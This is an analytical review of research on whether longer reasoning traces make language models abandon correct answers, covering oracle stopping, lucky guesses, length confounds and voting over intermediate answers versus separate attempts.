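Further thinking sometimes replaces a right answer with a wrong one, but on most tests it corrects more answers than it makes wrong. Estimates of how often models abandon a right answer range from about 2 percent to a third of questions. The highest estimates count every correct answer a model gives along the way, including lucky guesses.

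### How often models lose a correct answer

In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) split each trace at its line breaks and forced the model to answer before the first line and after every line. They call overthinking "verbose" if the trace still ends with the correct answer and "harmful" if it ends with a wrong one, as in the counting example.

The harmful rate is the share of questions on which this happens. Let zᵢ be 1 if the forced answer after line i is correct and 0 otherwise, in a trace of N lines. Then

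$$H = P\left(\max_{0 \le i \le N} z_i = 1\right) - P(z_N = 1)$$

The first term is the accuracy of oracle stopping, which ends each trace at its first correct forced answer. The second is the model's actual accuracy. The harmful rate therefore equals the gain from oracle stopping, so neither is evidence for the other.

Caldarella and colleagues mainly tested five models that answer questions about images, on six test sets. Oracle stopping beat the models' actual accuracy by nearly 10 points on average, and by 23.3 points for R1-VL on MathVision, a set of mathematics problems with images. They also tested Qwen3 and InternS1, an open-weight model for scientific work, on text-only questions. The table shows the text-only results and those from two of the image test sets, MathVerse (mathematics) and MMStar (general visual questions).

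| Model and test set | No thinking (%) | Full trace (%) | Oracle stopping (%) | Harmful rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 25.0 | 58.3 | 91.7 | 33.3 |
| InternS1, AIME 2025 | 11.1 | 38.9 | 72.2 | 33.3 |
| Qwen3, GPQA | 37.0 | 55.8 | 77.9 | 22.1 |
| InternS1, GPQA | 37.3 | 64.4 | 84.7 | 20.3 |
| R1-VL, MathVerse | 26.2 | 52.8 | 68.5 | 15.7 |
| VL-Rethinker, MMStar | 62.7 | 63.0 | 76.7 | 13.7 |

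By this measure, both text models reached the correct answer and then lost it on a third of the AIME questions. The AIME figures are based on few problems. The test has 30 questions, but 58.3 percent of 30 is 17.5, which is not a whole number, so the percentages must come from repeated runs or from a different number of questions.

### Lucky guesses

Lucky matches also inflate the score of oracle stopping, because it counts a correct answer even if the model only guessed it. With four options and ten independent guesses, at least one guess is right with probability 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94 percent. The last guess is right 25 percent of the time, so the harmful rate would be about 69 percent, even though the model never worked out an answer.

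Real forced answers are far from independent. Qwen3's traces on GPQA averaged about 126 lines. With that many independent guesses, oracle stopping would have scored almost 100 percent, but it scored 77.9 percent.

But even a single change of answer can inflate the harmful rate a lot. Suppose the model picks one of the four options at random and later switches to another, also at random. Each choice is right 25 percent of the time, and they can't both be right, so oracle stopping scores 50 percent and the model 25 percent. The harmful rate is 25 points, slightly more than Qwen3's on GPQA. Thinking hasn't lowered this model's accuracy, because the switch corrects as many answers as it makes wrong.

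Caldarella and colleagues reply that guessing should matter most on multiple-choice questions, where a guess is most likely to be right. But among questions with at least one correct forced answer, 24% of free-form questions ended with a wrong answer, compared with 11% of multiple-choice ones. This is good evidence that blind guessing isn't the whole explanation.

It doesn't rule out a large role for luck, though, because the two kinds of question may also differ in difficulty. Among questions where the model reached a correct answer at some point, the share that ended wrong depends on how many it gets right in the end. If a model loses a correct answer on 8 percent of all questions and ends right on 80 percent, the share is 8/88, or 9 percent. If it ends right on only 40 percent, the same loss gives 8/48, or 17 percent. Harder questions also tend to have longer traces, so there are more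 cuts at which a guess could be right by luck. Free-form guesses are also rarely completely random, and a model that is choosing between three numbers may give each of them at some cut.

The text-only tests have the same problem. AIME is free-form and GPQA is multiple-choice, but Qwen3's traces were also about three times as long on AIME as on GPQA, at 373 lines. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, but 373 independent blind guesses would still include the right one 31 percent of the time. Real forced answers vary less than independent guesses, which lowers the chance of including the right answer, but they are also more accurate than blind guesses, which raises it.

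Caldarella and colleagues also ran VL-Rethinker on MathVision with three random seeds. The correct answer tended to appear early on the same questions each time, which wouldn't happen by pure luck. But questions the model can answer without thinking and questions it never solves would alone produce much of that agreement, so the result is weak evidence about traces that reach a correct answer and then lose it.

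### What changes the answer

Caldarella and colleagues used another language model to classify the error in each of 4,842 harmful traces from the image tests. It compared the last prefix that gave a correct answer with the full trace, then classed the error as a misreading of the image, a miscalculation or a fault in the logic. Miscalculation was not the most common error for any model on any test set. On MathVerse, faulty logic caused more than half of the errors for four of the five models. In one trace, a model correctly answered six to a question about bricks, then misread the picture and changed its answer to five.

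Examples like this show that harmful overthinking happens, but the classification can't show how common it is. The judging model had instructions to choose a category even when the case was ambiguous, and no category covered lucky first guesses. If a model guessed correctly and then reasoned its way to a wrong answer, the judging model had to attribute the error to the later reasoning.

Caldarella and colleagues also conclude that shorter traces don't solve the problem. When they stopped each trace after five identical forced answers in a row, the average length fell from 17.2 lines to 8.9. Accuracy fell from 66.5 to 64.3 percent, and the harmful rate rose from 10.1 to 18.4 percent. The 18.4 percent figure doesn't fit their definition of the harmful rate. Of the full traces, 66.5 + 10.1 = 76.6 percent contained a correct forced answer. Shortening a trace can only remove forced answers, so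 the harmful rate could be at most 76.6 − 64.3 = 12.3 percent.

### Other estimates

*ThinkBrake* (2025) also reports a large effect. It ended the thinking of Qwen3-4B-Thinking at every sentence boundary and collected the resulting answers. On AIME, the model gave a correct answer at one or more boundaries for 61 percent of the questions where its final answer was wrong. A long trace has many boundaries, so some of these correct answers may also be lucky guesses.

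*Settle* (2026) uses a stricter oracle, which stops only where the answer is correct and stays correct at every later cut. This excludes both lucky guesses that the model soon drops and right answers that it really abandons, so the gain from this oracle must come from something else, most likely traces that hit the token limit before the model has given the answer it already has.

A low token limit can make long thinking look much more harmful than it is. On MATH-500, with a limit of about 8,000 tokens, the stricter oracle raised the accuracy of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 from 85.6 to 94.4 percent. With a limit of about 16,000 tokens, the oracle raised accuracy only from 94.0 to 95.4 percent.

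*Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) gives the lowest estimate of the gain from ordinary oracle stopping. Stopping each trace at its best checkpoint gained 1.8 points (uncertainty range 0 to 4.5) for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 2.5 points (0 to 6.2) for one with 7 billion. Few traces were worth stopping early, and they came from a small number of problems.

Differences in the models, the questions or the number of cuts may explain much of the gap between these figures and Caldarella and colleagues' 33 points. One remedy for lucky hits is to count a correct answer only if it persists. Datta and colleagues did something similar when they smoothed their data, accepting a new answer only after it had stayed the same for several consecutive sentences. A harmful rate calculated this way would exclude most brief lucky hits.

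Random variation in the forced answers can also make a right answer seem to turn wrong. *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey with its own experiments, tests whether correct answers turn wrong more often than random sampling alone would cause. It also finds that accuracy doesn't rise steadily with more thinking even when traces are stopped at random points. The reversals are therefore not a side effect of one particular stopping method.

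### How often thinking corrects a wrong answer

The harmful rate leaves out the questions on which thinking turns a wrong answer into a right one. Caldarella and colleagues' results give a rough idea of the balance between answers corrected and answers spoiled. If the answer without thinking is the starting point, the difference between the first two columns of figures in the table is the share of answers corrected minus the share spoiled. For Qwen3 on AIME 2025, the difference is 33.3 points, so thinking must have corrected the answer on at least a third of the questions. For VL-Rethinker on MMStar, it is only 0.3 points. Thinking corrected some answers there and spoiled almost as many, as would happen with a model that switches between guesses.

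Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, counted changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right without forcing any answers. They collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models, with 7 to 685 billion parameters, on five sets of mathematics problems. A language model marked each line that contained a proposed answer. Human reviewers checked 100 of the traces and agreed with 94 percent of the marks. The reasoning models wrote these answers unprompted, so fewer of them are right by chance than when answers are forced.

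More than 90 percent of the time, the next proposed answer was the same as the one before, or both were correct. A right answer replaced a wrong one usually less than 2 percent of the time. Yet the last answer was right more often than the first, by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points depending on the model. The 100 checked traces contained 426 proposed answers, so a model had on average about three chances per trace to change its answer, and a small rate of correction at each chance adds up.

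Kang and colleagues then trained a small model to detect proposed answers, and used it to end Qwen3-8B's thinking at the first one. Average accuracy fell from 84.7 to 80.9 percent, so thinking past the first proposed answer helped more than it hurt on these problems. The loss was largest on AIME 2025, at 5.8 points. Stopping early reduced the number of tokens by 30 percent.

### Why are long traces wrong more often?

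Many studies find that wrong answers come with longer traces. Differences in question difficulty can produce this pattern even if long thinking doesn't cause errors. Suppose a model writes 1,000 tokens on each easy question and gets 95 percent right, and 8,000 tokens on each hard question and gets 40 percent right. Its long traces are wrong 12 times as often as its short ones, even if stopping the long ones earlier would not correct any answers.

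In *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, Su, Healey and colleagues (2025) sampled ten answers to each question from two models with 1.5 billion parameters. On MATH, the larger collection from which MATH-500 comes, one model's correct answers averaged 2,907 tokens and its wrong answers 6,521. Answers were shortest on questions that a model always got right and longest on those it always got wrong.

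To remove the effect of difficulty, Su and colleagues also ranked the ten answers to each question by length and compared accuracy at each rank. Accuracy was highest for the shortest, second-shortest or fourth-shortest answer, depending on the model and the test set, and fell towards the longest.

Even this comparison doesn't show that length causes error, because a bad start may cause both. A model that misreads a question or starts with a method that can't work may write more as it tries to recover, and it is also more likely to fail. The token limit may also strengthen the link between length and error. Su and colleagues allowed about 8,000 tokens per answer, and the average wrong answer on MATH was not far below that. Many of the longest answers probably hit the limit before reaching a conclusion, and so counted as wrong.

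Studies from 2026 confirm the pattern, but only on some kinds of question. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) also compares answers to the same question. Length made little difference on easy questions, which the model got right at almost any length, or on the hardest, which it got wrong at any length. On questions that the model solved only some of the time, accuracy was highest near or slightly below the average length of a correct answer, and lower for shorter and longer answers. *Adaptive Look, Flexible Thought* (2026) examines questions about images. Wrong answers had longer traces on tests of reasoning, but length and accuracy showed no clear relation on tests of perception. The paper attributes the longer traces to harder problems. Difficulty may not be the only influence, since Hu and colleagues cite evidence that length often reflects how closely a problem resembles the training data.

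Caldarella and colleagues found that once a forced answer was correct, the chance that it was still correct about 100 lines later was 0.2. Difficulty may also help explain this result. The traces in their image tests averaged about 17 lines, so the few that ran for another 100 lines probably came from unusually hard questions.

### Experiments that change the length

To find out whether longer thinking itself causes errors, researchers have to control its length. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, did this with three small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. Whenever a model was about to end its thinking, they blocked the closing marker and inserted "Wait". The smallest model normally used 385 tokens per question on GSM8K and got 82.2 percent right. With more thinking, its accuracy rose to 87.3 percent at 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3 percent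 at 15,980.

The questions were the same throughout, so difficulty can't explain the fall. Too much thinking can do harm. But the experiment doesn't show that the model normally thinks too long, because the first extensions helped and 15,980 tokens is more than 40 times what the model would normally write on these grade-school problems.

Ghosal and colleagues explain the rise and fall with a simple mathematical model. It treats answers as points on a line, drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The reward is highest at the correct point μ* and falls away on both sides in a bell curve with variance τ². The expected reward is

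$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi(\sigma^2+\tau^2)}}\,\exp\left(-\frac{(\mu-\mu^*)^2}{2(\sigma^2+\tau^2)}\right)$$

If the typical answer is far from the correct one, widening the spread at first puts more answers near the correct one. The expected reward peaks when σ² + τ² equals (μ − μ*)². Beyond that, a wider spread puts too many answers far from the correct one. Ghosal and colleagues suggest that extra thinking mainly widens the spread, which would make the early gain in accuracy an illusion. As evidence, they show that the entropy of the smallest model's answers on GSM8K rose from 0.23 to 2.79 as its thinking grew from 385 to 6,136 tokens.

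The comparison with real answers is loose. On a mathematics test, a nearly right answer gets no credit, so a wider spread doesn't help in the way the formula implies. Entropy would also rise if the extra text disrupted the model's reasoning. Whatever the cause, the model gave more correct answers, with accuracy rising from 82.2 to 87.3 percent.

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, tested larger models, including Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1. They varied reasoning length in two ways. In the controlled setup, they asked for more or less thinking in the prompt, or used the model's effort setting. In the natural setup, they set no length, sampled five answers per question and ranked them by reasoning length.

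Most of the tasks were designed to mislead. One task began with a sentence such as "You have an apple and an orange", added irrelevant statements about probability and asked how many fruits there were. The answer was always two. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right without thinking, but in both setups its accuracy fell to between 85 and 90 percent as it thought longer. The traces show the model returning to the irrelevant numbers and trying to use them. When the distractors were pieces of Python code, more thinking lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy to about 80 percent in the controlled setup but raised o3's.

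In another task, the models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. With more thinking, Claude Opus 4 relied less on hours of study, the best predictor, and more on sleep and stress. Adding examples of other students and their grades to the prompt largely solved the problem.

The two setups sometimes gave different results. With five distractors in the fruit task, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy in the natural setup fell from 70 percent for its shortest answers to 30 percent for its longest, but it did not fall this way when Gema and colleagues controlled the length. On logic puzzles, longer answers were also more consistently worse in the natural setup. Gema and colleagues infer that models are more likely to overthink when they choose the length themselves. But the natural setup has the same weakness as Su and colleagues' ranking, because a model that gets stuck writes more and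 also fails more often. The controlled results are better evidence of whether length itself causes errors, although the models followed the requested lengths only loosely.

Gema and colleagues found that longer thinking can lower the accuracy of even large commercial models on questions that contain tempting but irrelevant material. They found no such decline on standard arithmetic tests, including GSM8K, and they acknowledge that their mostly artificial tasks may not reflect ordinary use.

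Thinking can lead a model to give more wrong answers to factual questions without turning right answers into wrong ones. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) compares models with and without thinking on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. With thinking, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 20.1 to 41.4 percent, and its rate of hallucination (made-up answers) fell from 24.5 to 14.9 percent. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy also rose, from 12.6 to 22.4 percent, but so did its hallucination rate, from 29.1 to 48.1 percent. Both could rise because the model left fewer questions unanswered, so many of its new errors were probably on questions it would otherwise have declined to answer.

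## Does a vote over answers from one trace beat its last answer?

In most published comparisons, the vote scores higher than the last answer, but only by a few questions on a test of 30. It's much less clear that voting caused the gain, because the method also gave the model more tokens and more attempts than the baseline had.

### The subthought method

Hammoud and colleagues published the method in April 2025. It has five steps:

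1. The model solves the problem once with greedy decoding. The answer at the end of this trace, the last answer, is the baseline.
2. A program splits the trace into subthoughts at marker words such as "Wait", "Alternatively" and "Hmm". Each marker opens a new subthought. A trace without markers counts as one subthought.
3. The model receives the problem and the trace up to the end of the first subthought, and completes the solution from there. It does the same from the end of every later subthought. The final prefix is the whole trace.
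4. Another language model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, extracts the answer from each completion. If there is no answer in a box, it picks the number most likely to be the answer.
5. The most frequent answer wins.

The last step uses the majority-vote formula, but the votes come from n continuations of one trace, one for each subthought. Ties go to the answer that appeared first, so if all n answers differ, the method returns the one from the first cut, where the model had done the least reasoning.

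In the counting example, the trace's last answer is 70, but the vote over free continuations gives the correct answer, 60. The vote works because the trace's ending is unusual for this model, which reaches 60 when it continues from any earlier cut.

A vote can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. Suppose a model nearly always fails to remove the ten numbers counted twice, but corrects the mistake in the final step of this trace. Its continuations would give 70 four times and 60 once, so the vote would return 70 even though the last answer, 60, is right. Whether voting along a trace helps therefore depends on whether late steps more often spoil a right answer or correct a wrong one.

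### Results on two mathematics tests

Hammoud and colleagues tested seven open-weight models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. They ran each model with both greedy and sampled continuations, for a total of 28 comparisons between the vote and the last answer. The table shows the largest gains and the two losses they report. Each benchmark has 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.33 points.

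| Model | Test | Continuations | Change (points) | Change (problems) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light-R1-7B-DS | AIME 2024 | sampled | +13.33 | +4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | AIME 2025 | greedy | +10 | +3 |
| Skywork-OR1-Math-7B | AIME 2025 | sampled | +10 | +3 |
| QwQ-32B | AIME 2024 | sampled | +10 | +3 |
| QwQ-32B | AIME 2025 | sampled | −3.33 | −1 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | AIME 2024 | greedy | −6.66 | −2 |

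Sampled continuations tended to gain more than greedy ones, especially on AIME 2024. Hammoud and colleagues suggest this is because sampling explores more alternatives around the original trace. But the pattern is not stable. With the same settings, QwQ-32B solved three more problems on one year's test and one fewer on the next year's.

None of these gains is convincing by itself. Suppose the vote corrected four of Light-R1's answers and spoiled none. If each change were equally likely to help or hurt, all four would help one time in 16, and this was the best of 28 results. The overall pattern of common gains and rare losses is better evidence, but the 28 comparisons reuse the same 60 problems, and the greedy and sampled versions share a baseline trace. Any flaw in the baseline would also produce gains across all the models.

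Hammoud and colleagues write that they did not observe a case in which the last answer was right and the vote wrong, but their results contradict this. DeepScaleR's net loss of two problems requires at least two such cases, and QwQ-32B's loss requires at least one. They may have meant only the few plotted problems they were discussing, but those come from AIME 2024 with greedy continuations, the setting in which DeepScaleR lost two. They attribute the losses partly to noise, which is plausible for one or two problems, but gains of that size may also be noise.

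### More room to finish

The baseline may have scored too low because of a token limit. Hammoud and colleagues limited the original trace to 8,192 tokens but allowed each continuation another 8,192 after its prefix. With a cut at 6,000 tokens, the prefix and continuation could therefore total 14,192 tokens.

If a model needs 12,000 tokens to solve a problem, an original trace capped at 8,192 tokens stops without a conclusion, and the extracting model has to pick a number from unfinished work. Each continuation gets another 8,192 tokens, so it can finish if its prefix is at least 3,808 tokens long. With evenly spaced cuts, just over half of the continuations qualify. If they all reach the right answer, that answer wins the vote, even though the original trace never abandoned a right answer and the model only needed more tokens.

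I infer that this happened often, but Hammoud and colleagues don't report how many traces reached the limit. 8,192 tokens is a low limit for AIME. The small Qwen3 model that Tu and colleagues tested wrote far more than that per question, even after they closed its thinking section early.

The gains with greedy continuations also suggest that something other than voting helped. Greedy continuations should only repeat the original trace and its answer, yet with them the 14-billion-parameter model solved three more problems. Extra length would explain this, because a continuation could repeat the trace up to where the length limit had stopped it and then continue to an answer.

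The prompt format is another possible cause. The paper describes prompting the model to continue its reasoning, but the illustration on the Hammoud and colleagues project page shows the thinking section closed at every cut. If the experiments did the same, the model had to start writing its solution at once, and that alone could make its greedy output differ from the trace. The answers would then be forced answers with plenty of room for working, rather than free continuations.

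Hammoud and colleagues compare the vote only with the answer from the original call. Their method already produces a fairer baseline, the answer from the last of the n continuations, which starts from the complete trace and has 8,192 tokens to finish it. If the vote also beat that answer, running out of tokens in the original call could not explain the gain.

### One attempt against many

The baseline is also a single attempt, while the vote counts one answer for every subthought. Voting over several attempts usually raises accuracy, wherever the attempts start. If a model solves a question 60 percent of the time, a majority vote over 11 independent attempts is right at least 75 percent of the time. Continuations of one trace are not independent, so voting over them should help less, but some gain would be normal even if intermediate points in a trace had no special value.

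The extra attempts also use a lot of compute, as Hammoud and colleagues acknowledge. An ordinary majority vote is therefore the more relevant comparison, and Iwase and colleagues found that the method did not consistently beat it when both used the same amount of compute.

Hammoud and colleagues prefer the explanation that a trace can "derail near the end" after the model has repeatedly found the right answer. The studies of harmful overthinking show that this does happen, but other experiments suggest that it is too rare to produce large gains. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* sampled four continuations from each of 379 points at which the forced answer was already correct. All four kept the correct answer at 348 points, and at least two lost it at only 13.

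They also tried to derail the model. At 90 points where the forced answer was correct, they inserted a sentence beginning "Wait, I made an error earlier" that led to a wrong answer. Forced answers taken immediately afterwards were correct only 32.2 percent of the time, and 64.4 percent repeated the inserted answer. But when the model could keep thinking, it ended with the correct answer 93.6 percent of the time, compared with 94.4 percent without the insertion. A single slip late in a trace is therefore unlikely to make the last answer wrong if the model has enough space left to correct it. The risk is greater if the thinking ends right after the slip, as in the counting example, or if the model hits a token limit.

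### How much the answers vary

The answers from one trace may be useful even if nobody votes over them. The formula for the Shannon entropy that Hammoud and colleagues use to measure their variety is

$$H = -\sum_{a} p(a)\,\log_2 p(a)$$

Here p(a) is the share of the n answers that equal a, and the sum runs over the different answers. The illustration on the project page asks for the area of a garden that measures 12 by 8 meters. The five intermediate answers are 20, 90, 96, 96 and 50. Three answers have a share of 0.2 and one has a share of 0.4, so

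$$H = 3 \times 0.2 \times \log_2 5 \;+\; 0.4 \times \log_2 2.5 \approx 1.39 + 0.53 = 1.92 \text{ bits}$$

The maximum entropy for five answers is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, when all five differ. In this example, the vote gives the right area, 96, and the last answer is 50. A user who saw the high entropy would be right not to trust the last answer, but the entropy would be just as high if the vote were wrong.

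For every model that Hammoud and colleagues plotted, the average entropy on both AIME tests was lower for problems the model got right than for problems it got wrong. They propose showing entropy to users as a sign of how much to trust an answer. They don't test how well an entropy threshold would separate right answers from wrong ones, and the entropies of the two groups could overlap a lot even though their averages differ.

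The length of the trace may account for part of the difference. With n answers, entropy can't exceed log₂ n, so the maximum is 3 bits for a trace with 8 subthoughts and 5 bits for one with 32. Wrong answers tend to come from longer traces, which usually contain more marker words and so have a higher maximum. The token limit could also contribute. When it cuts off continuations before they reach an answer, the extracting model may pick a different number from each, which raises the entropy on the same problems where the original trace hit the limit.

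Difficulty is another confounder, because a model's answers vary more and are wrong more often on hard problems. Iwase and colleagues control for this by comparing right and wrong traces on the same problem when they test whether an answer returns. On AIME 2025, right answers came back 70 to 96 percent of the time, depending on the model, and wrong answers 26 to 62 percent. So stability helps distinguish right answers from wrong ones even when difficulty is held fixed. But voting along one trace is limited because many wrong answers are also stable enough to win.

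Entropy doesn't depend on the order of the answers. The sequence 70, 60, 60, 60, 60 has the same entropy as 60, 60, 60, 60, 70, although the model settles on 60 in the first and abandons it in the second. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) tracks the model's uncertainty from step to step in a chain of thought. The total fall in entropy had no significant relation to whether the final answer was right. But when entropy fell at every step, the odds of a right answer were 2.5 times as high as in other chains. If the other chains were right half the time, these would be right 71 percent of the time. The paper recommends using this signal to pick out doubtful answers to retry, not to certify that an answer is correct.

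### Voting after every intermediate question

*ReHoPER* (Ahmadnia and Caragea, 2026) also counts answers from unfinished reasoning, but it doesn't cut a trace. The model lists questions that would help with the problem and answers the first one. It then answers the original problem using everything it has worked out so far, and this prediction counts as a vote. Next it writes a new list based on what it has learned, and the cycle repeats up to ten times.

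The method runs six such paths with random sampling. Together with one prediction made before any questions, this gives up to 1 + 6 × 10 = 61 votes. The most frequent prediction wins, and alphabetical order settles ties.

Ahmadnia and Caragea store every prediction, so they can compare several ways of choosing an answer from the same runs. They averaged the results over 63 combinations of model, task and prompt. The latest prediction from a single path was right 55.5 percent of the time. A vote over the latest predictions from all six paths was right 62.2 percent of the time, and adding all the earlier predictions to the vote raised this to 64.6 percent. The vote that included earlier predictions was the best or joint best method in 48 of the 63 combinations.

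Most of the improvement, 6.7 points, therefore came from voting across separate paths, while keeping the earlier predictions added 2.4 points. On a task of picking letters out of words, later predictions tended to be more accurate than earlier ones, yet the earlier ones still improved the vote. Ahmadnia and Caragea conclude that useful evidence is spread over the whole path.

Some of the 2.4 points may simply come from breaking ties. Six votes can easily tie, and breaking ties alphabetically is no better than chance at picking the right answer. Up to 55 more votes would break many of those ties, even if they mostly repeated the answers from the six paths. Comparing the full vote with a vote over the latest predictions from more paths could separate the two effects.

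Ahmadnia and Caragea also take a vote within each path, which is the closest equivalent to the subthought method. The vote over all paths generally ended up more accurate than this single-path vote. They compare the single-path vote with the average accuracy of all predictions on that path, not with its last prediction, so their results don't show whether voting along one path beats taking its final answer.

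The headline result is larger. Ahmadnia and Caragea report average gains of 5.8 to 8.4 points over an ordinary majority vote across 61 separate attempts, depending on the phrase that opens the model's reply. But this comparison measures the effect of the intermediate questions as well as the voting, and the questions seem to matter more. In one task, the model has to join the second-to-last letters of four words. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters scored 32.5 percent with a vote over 61 separate attempts and 35.1 percent with 181, but 79.3 percent with the new method, which has it work through the words one at a time.

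Models that already reason at length gained little from voting. When Ahmadnia and Caragea added no opening phrase, voting lowered gpt-oss's average accuracy from 78.9 to 77.9 percent and raised that of Qwen3 in thinking mode from 79.1 to 80.2 percent. Qwen3 gained much more when the reply had to open with "Let's think step by step", but with that phrase its baseline scores were the same whether thinking mode was on or off. The phrase apparently stopped the baseline from thinking, which would mean that much of the gain came from the model's normal reasoning rather than from voting.

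### Other ways to combine answers over time

*ParaTempo* (2026) combines votes within each trace with votes across traces. It runs several traces in parallel and prompts each for an answer every 500 tokens. It weights the answers by a confidence measure that accounts for how each trace's answers develop, and ends the run when one answer has enough weight. Traces that have already stopped can still contribute votes. The main purpose is to save time and tokens, whereas the subthought method uses extra tokens to try to improve the answer.

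Diffusion language models draft the whole text and revise it over many steps instead of writing from left to right, so a provisional answer is available at each step with almost no extra computation. *Time Is a Feature* (2025) takes a weighted vote over these answers without running the model any further. Here too, answers varied less during generation on questions that the model got right. But the drafts are successive versions of the same text, not prefixes of a growing argument, so a successful vote over them would not show that voting along an ordinary reasoning trace works.

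## Does it beat separate attempts at the same cost?

Voting over answers from one trace does not reliably beat an ordinary majority vote over separate attempts that uses as many tokens. Partial traces are more useful for deciding how much each attempt's vote should count. A system can cut each attempt near its end and have the model finish it again. Answers that the model reaches again should get more weight, and this weighting can save many tokens.

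### Why votes from one trace count for less

Answers taken from one trace share its beginning and any mistake in it, so even a unanimous vote may only repeat one error. Statisticians measure the loss as an effective number of votes. For n votes in which every pair has correlation ρ, it is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

The correlation ρ is 0 if knowing whether one vote is right doesn't help predict whether another is, and 1 if all the votes are always right or wrong together. The formula comes from the variance of an average. Averaging n independent votes divides the variance of a single vote by n, and correlation multiplies that by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. With ρ = 0.5, 20 votes carry as much information as about 1.9 independent ones (20/10.5). Adding more votes hardly helps, because the effective number can't exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 here.

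Suppose a model makes a good start on 60 percent of its attempts at a question. Continuations of a good start are right 90 percent of the time, and continuations of a bad start 15 percent. A single attempt is then right 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 60 percent of the time. A vote over 20 continuations of one start is almost always right after a good start and almost always wrong after a bad one, so it is also right about 60 percent of the time. Twenty separate attempts usually include both good and bad starts, and a vote over them is right at least 81 percent of the time. The correlation in correctness between two continuations of the same start is 0.56.

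Continuations use fewer tokens than full attempts, but the savings don't make up for the correlation between their answers. Twenty free continuations from evenly spaced cuts take about as many tokens as ten full traces, so together with the original trace they use enough tokens for 11 separate attempts. The 20 continuations match 11 independent votes only if their correlation is about 0.04 or less, which is implausible for texts that share much of their reasoning.

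Iwase and colleagues compared the subthought method, which votes over continuations of a single trace, with a majority vote over separate attempts. At equal cost, the subthought method did not consistently do better. Hammoud and colleagues reported gains of up to 13 points for the method, but they measured against a single answer, so their results don't conflict with this one.

### Sampling at many depths

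Forced answers are much cheaper than free continuations, so a system can afford to take them from many traces at once. Liao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Fractured Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, vary three quantities: the number of separate traces n, the number of cut depths H in each trace, and the number of answers m from each cut. In most of their experiments they cut each trace into 16 equal parts and had the model write a solution after each part. The total number of tokens is

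$$B = n\,\left(C_{\text{thinking}} + m\,H\,C_{\text{solution}}\right)$$

where C_thinking is the average length of a trace and C_solution the average length of a written solution. The trace is usually by far the longer of the two, and the system pays for it only once. With a trace of 8,000 tokens and solutions of 500, one answer at each of 16 depths costs 8,000 + 16 × 500 = 16,000 tokens. An ordinary attempt costs 8,500, so the 16 answers cost as much as 1.9 attempts. By the formula for effective votes, they also carry the information of 1.9 independent votes if their correlation is 0.5. At these prices, sampling along the trace pays off only if the correlation is lower than that and the early answers are as accurate as the late ones.

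Liao and colleagues mostly report pass@k, counting every collected answer among the k. On five sets of mathematics and science questions, each doubling of the token budget raised pass@k by about the same amount. The rise was steepest when the extra tokens went into cutting traces at more depths, rather than into more traces or more answers per cut.

Liao and colleagues explain this by the correlation between failures. If two answers fail with probabilities q₁ and q₂, the chance that both fail is q₁q₂ plus the covariance of the two failures. When q₁ = q₂ = 0.4, both fail 16 percent of the time if the failures are independent and 40 percent of the time if they always occur together. Answers from distant depths of the same trace often failed on different occasions, most clearly on GPQA-Diamond, which also showed the largest gains in pass@k. But GPQA-Diamond has only four options per question,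 so some of these gains may come from lucky guesses, which pass@k counts as correct answers.

### A correct answer still has to be chosen

Pass@k is only an upper limit on the accuracy of a chosen answer. When Liao and colleagues chose the answer by vote, most of the advantage of extra depths disappeared. The table shows their results for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, averaged over the five test sets. In the last column, a reward model (a separate model trained to score solutions) picks the answer it scores highest. All rows use 16 traces per question.

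| Answers in the collection | Number | Majority vote (%) | Reward model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of each trace | 16 | 66.7 | 60.4 |
| All 16 depths | 256 | 65.3 | 61.4 |
| Last four depths | 64 | 69.9 | 68.0 |
| All 16 depths, later ones weighted more | 256 | 70.3 | 69.8 |
| Last four depths, four answers at each | 256 | 71.3 | 70.8 |

Voting over all 16 depths did worse than the ordinary vote, which ignores the intermediate answers, because the early answers were less accurate and numerous enough to outvote the late ones. Keeping only the last four depths raised accuracy by 4.6 points over using all of them, and by about 3 points over the ordinary vote. The weighted version gives an answer at depth t a weight proportional to t, so the last answer counts 16 times as much as the first.

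Most of the 3-point average gain over the ordinary vote comes from two questions. One of the five test sets, from the AI Mathematical Olympiad, has ten questions, so a single extra correct answer there adds 2 points to the average. One question on AIME 2025 adds another 0.7. Liao and colleagues also chose the last four depths after seeing that accuracy rose with depth on these same tests. The rows differ in token use too, since every intermediate solution adds tokens to the same 16 traces. The experiment shows that including early answers can make a vote less accurate, but it doesn't show that adding late intermediate answers works better than using those tokens for a few more separate attempts.

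A majority vote over complete responses can also miss a correct answer that is among them. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) took 16 full responses to each of 150 competition questions from three open-weight models. The majority vote was right 78.4 percent of the time, while at least one of the 16 answers was correct 87.7 percent of the time. When the vote was wrong, the 16 included a correct answer only 43 percent of the time, so even a perfect method of choosing among them would have left most of the errors.

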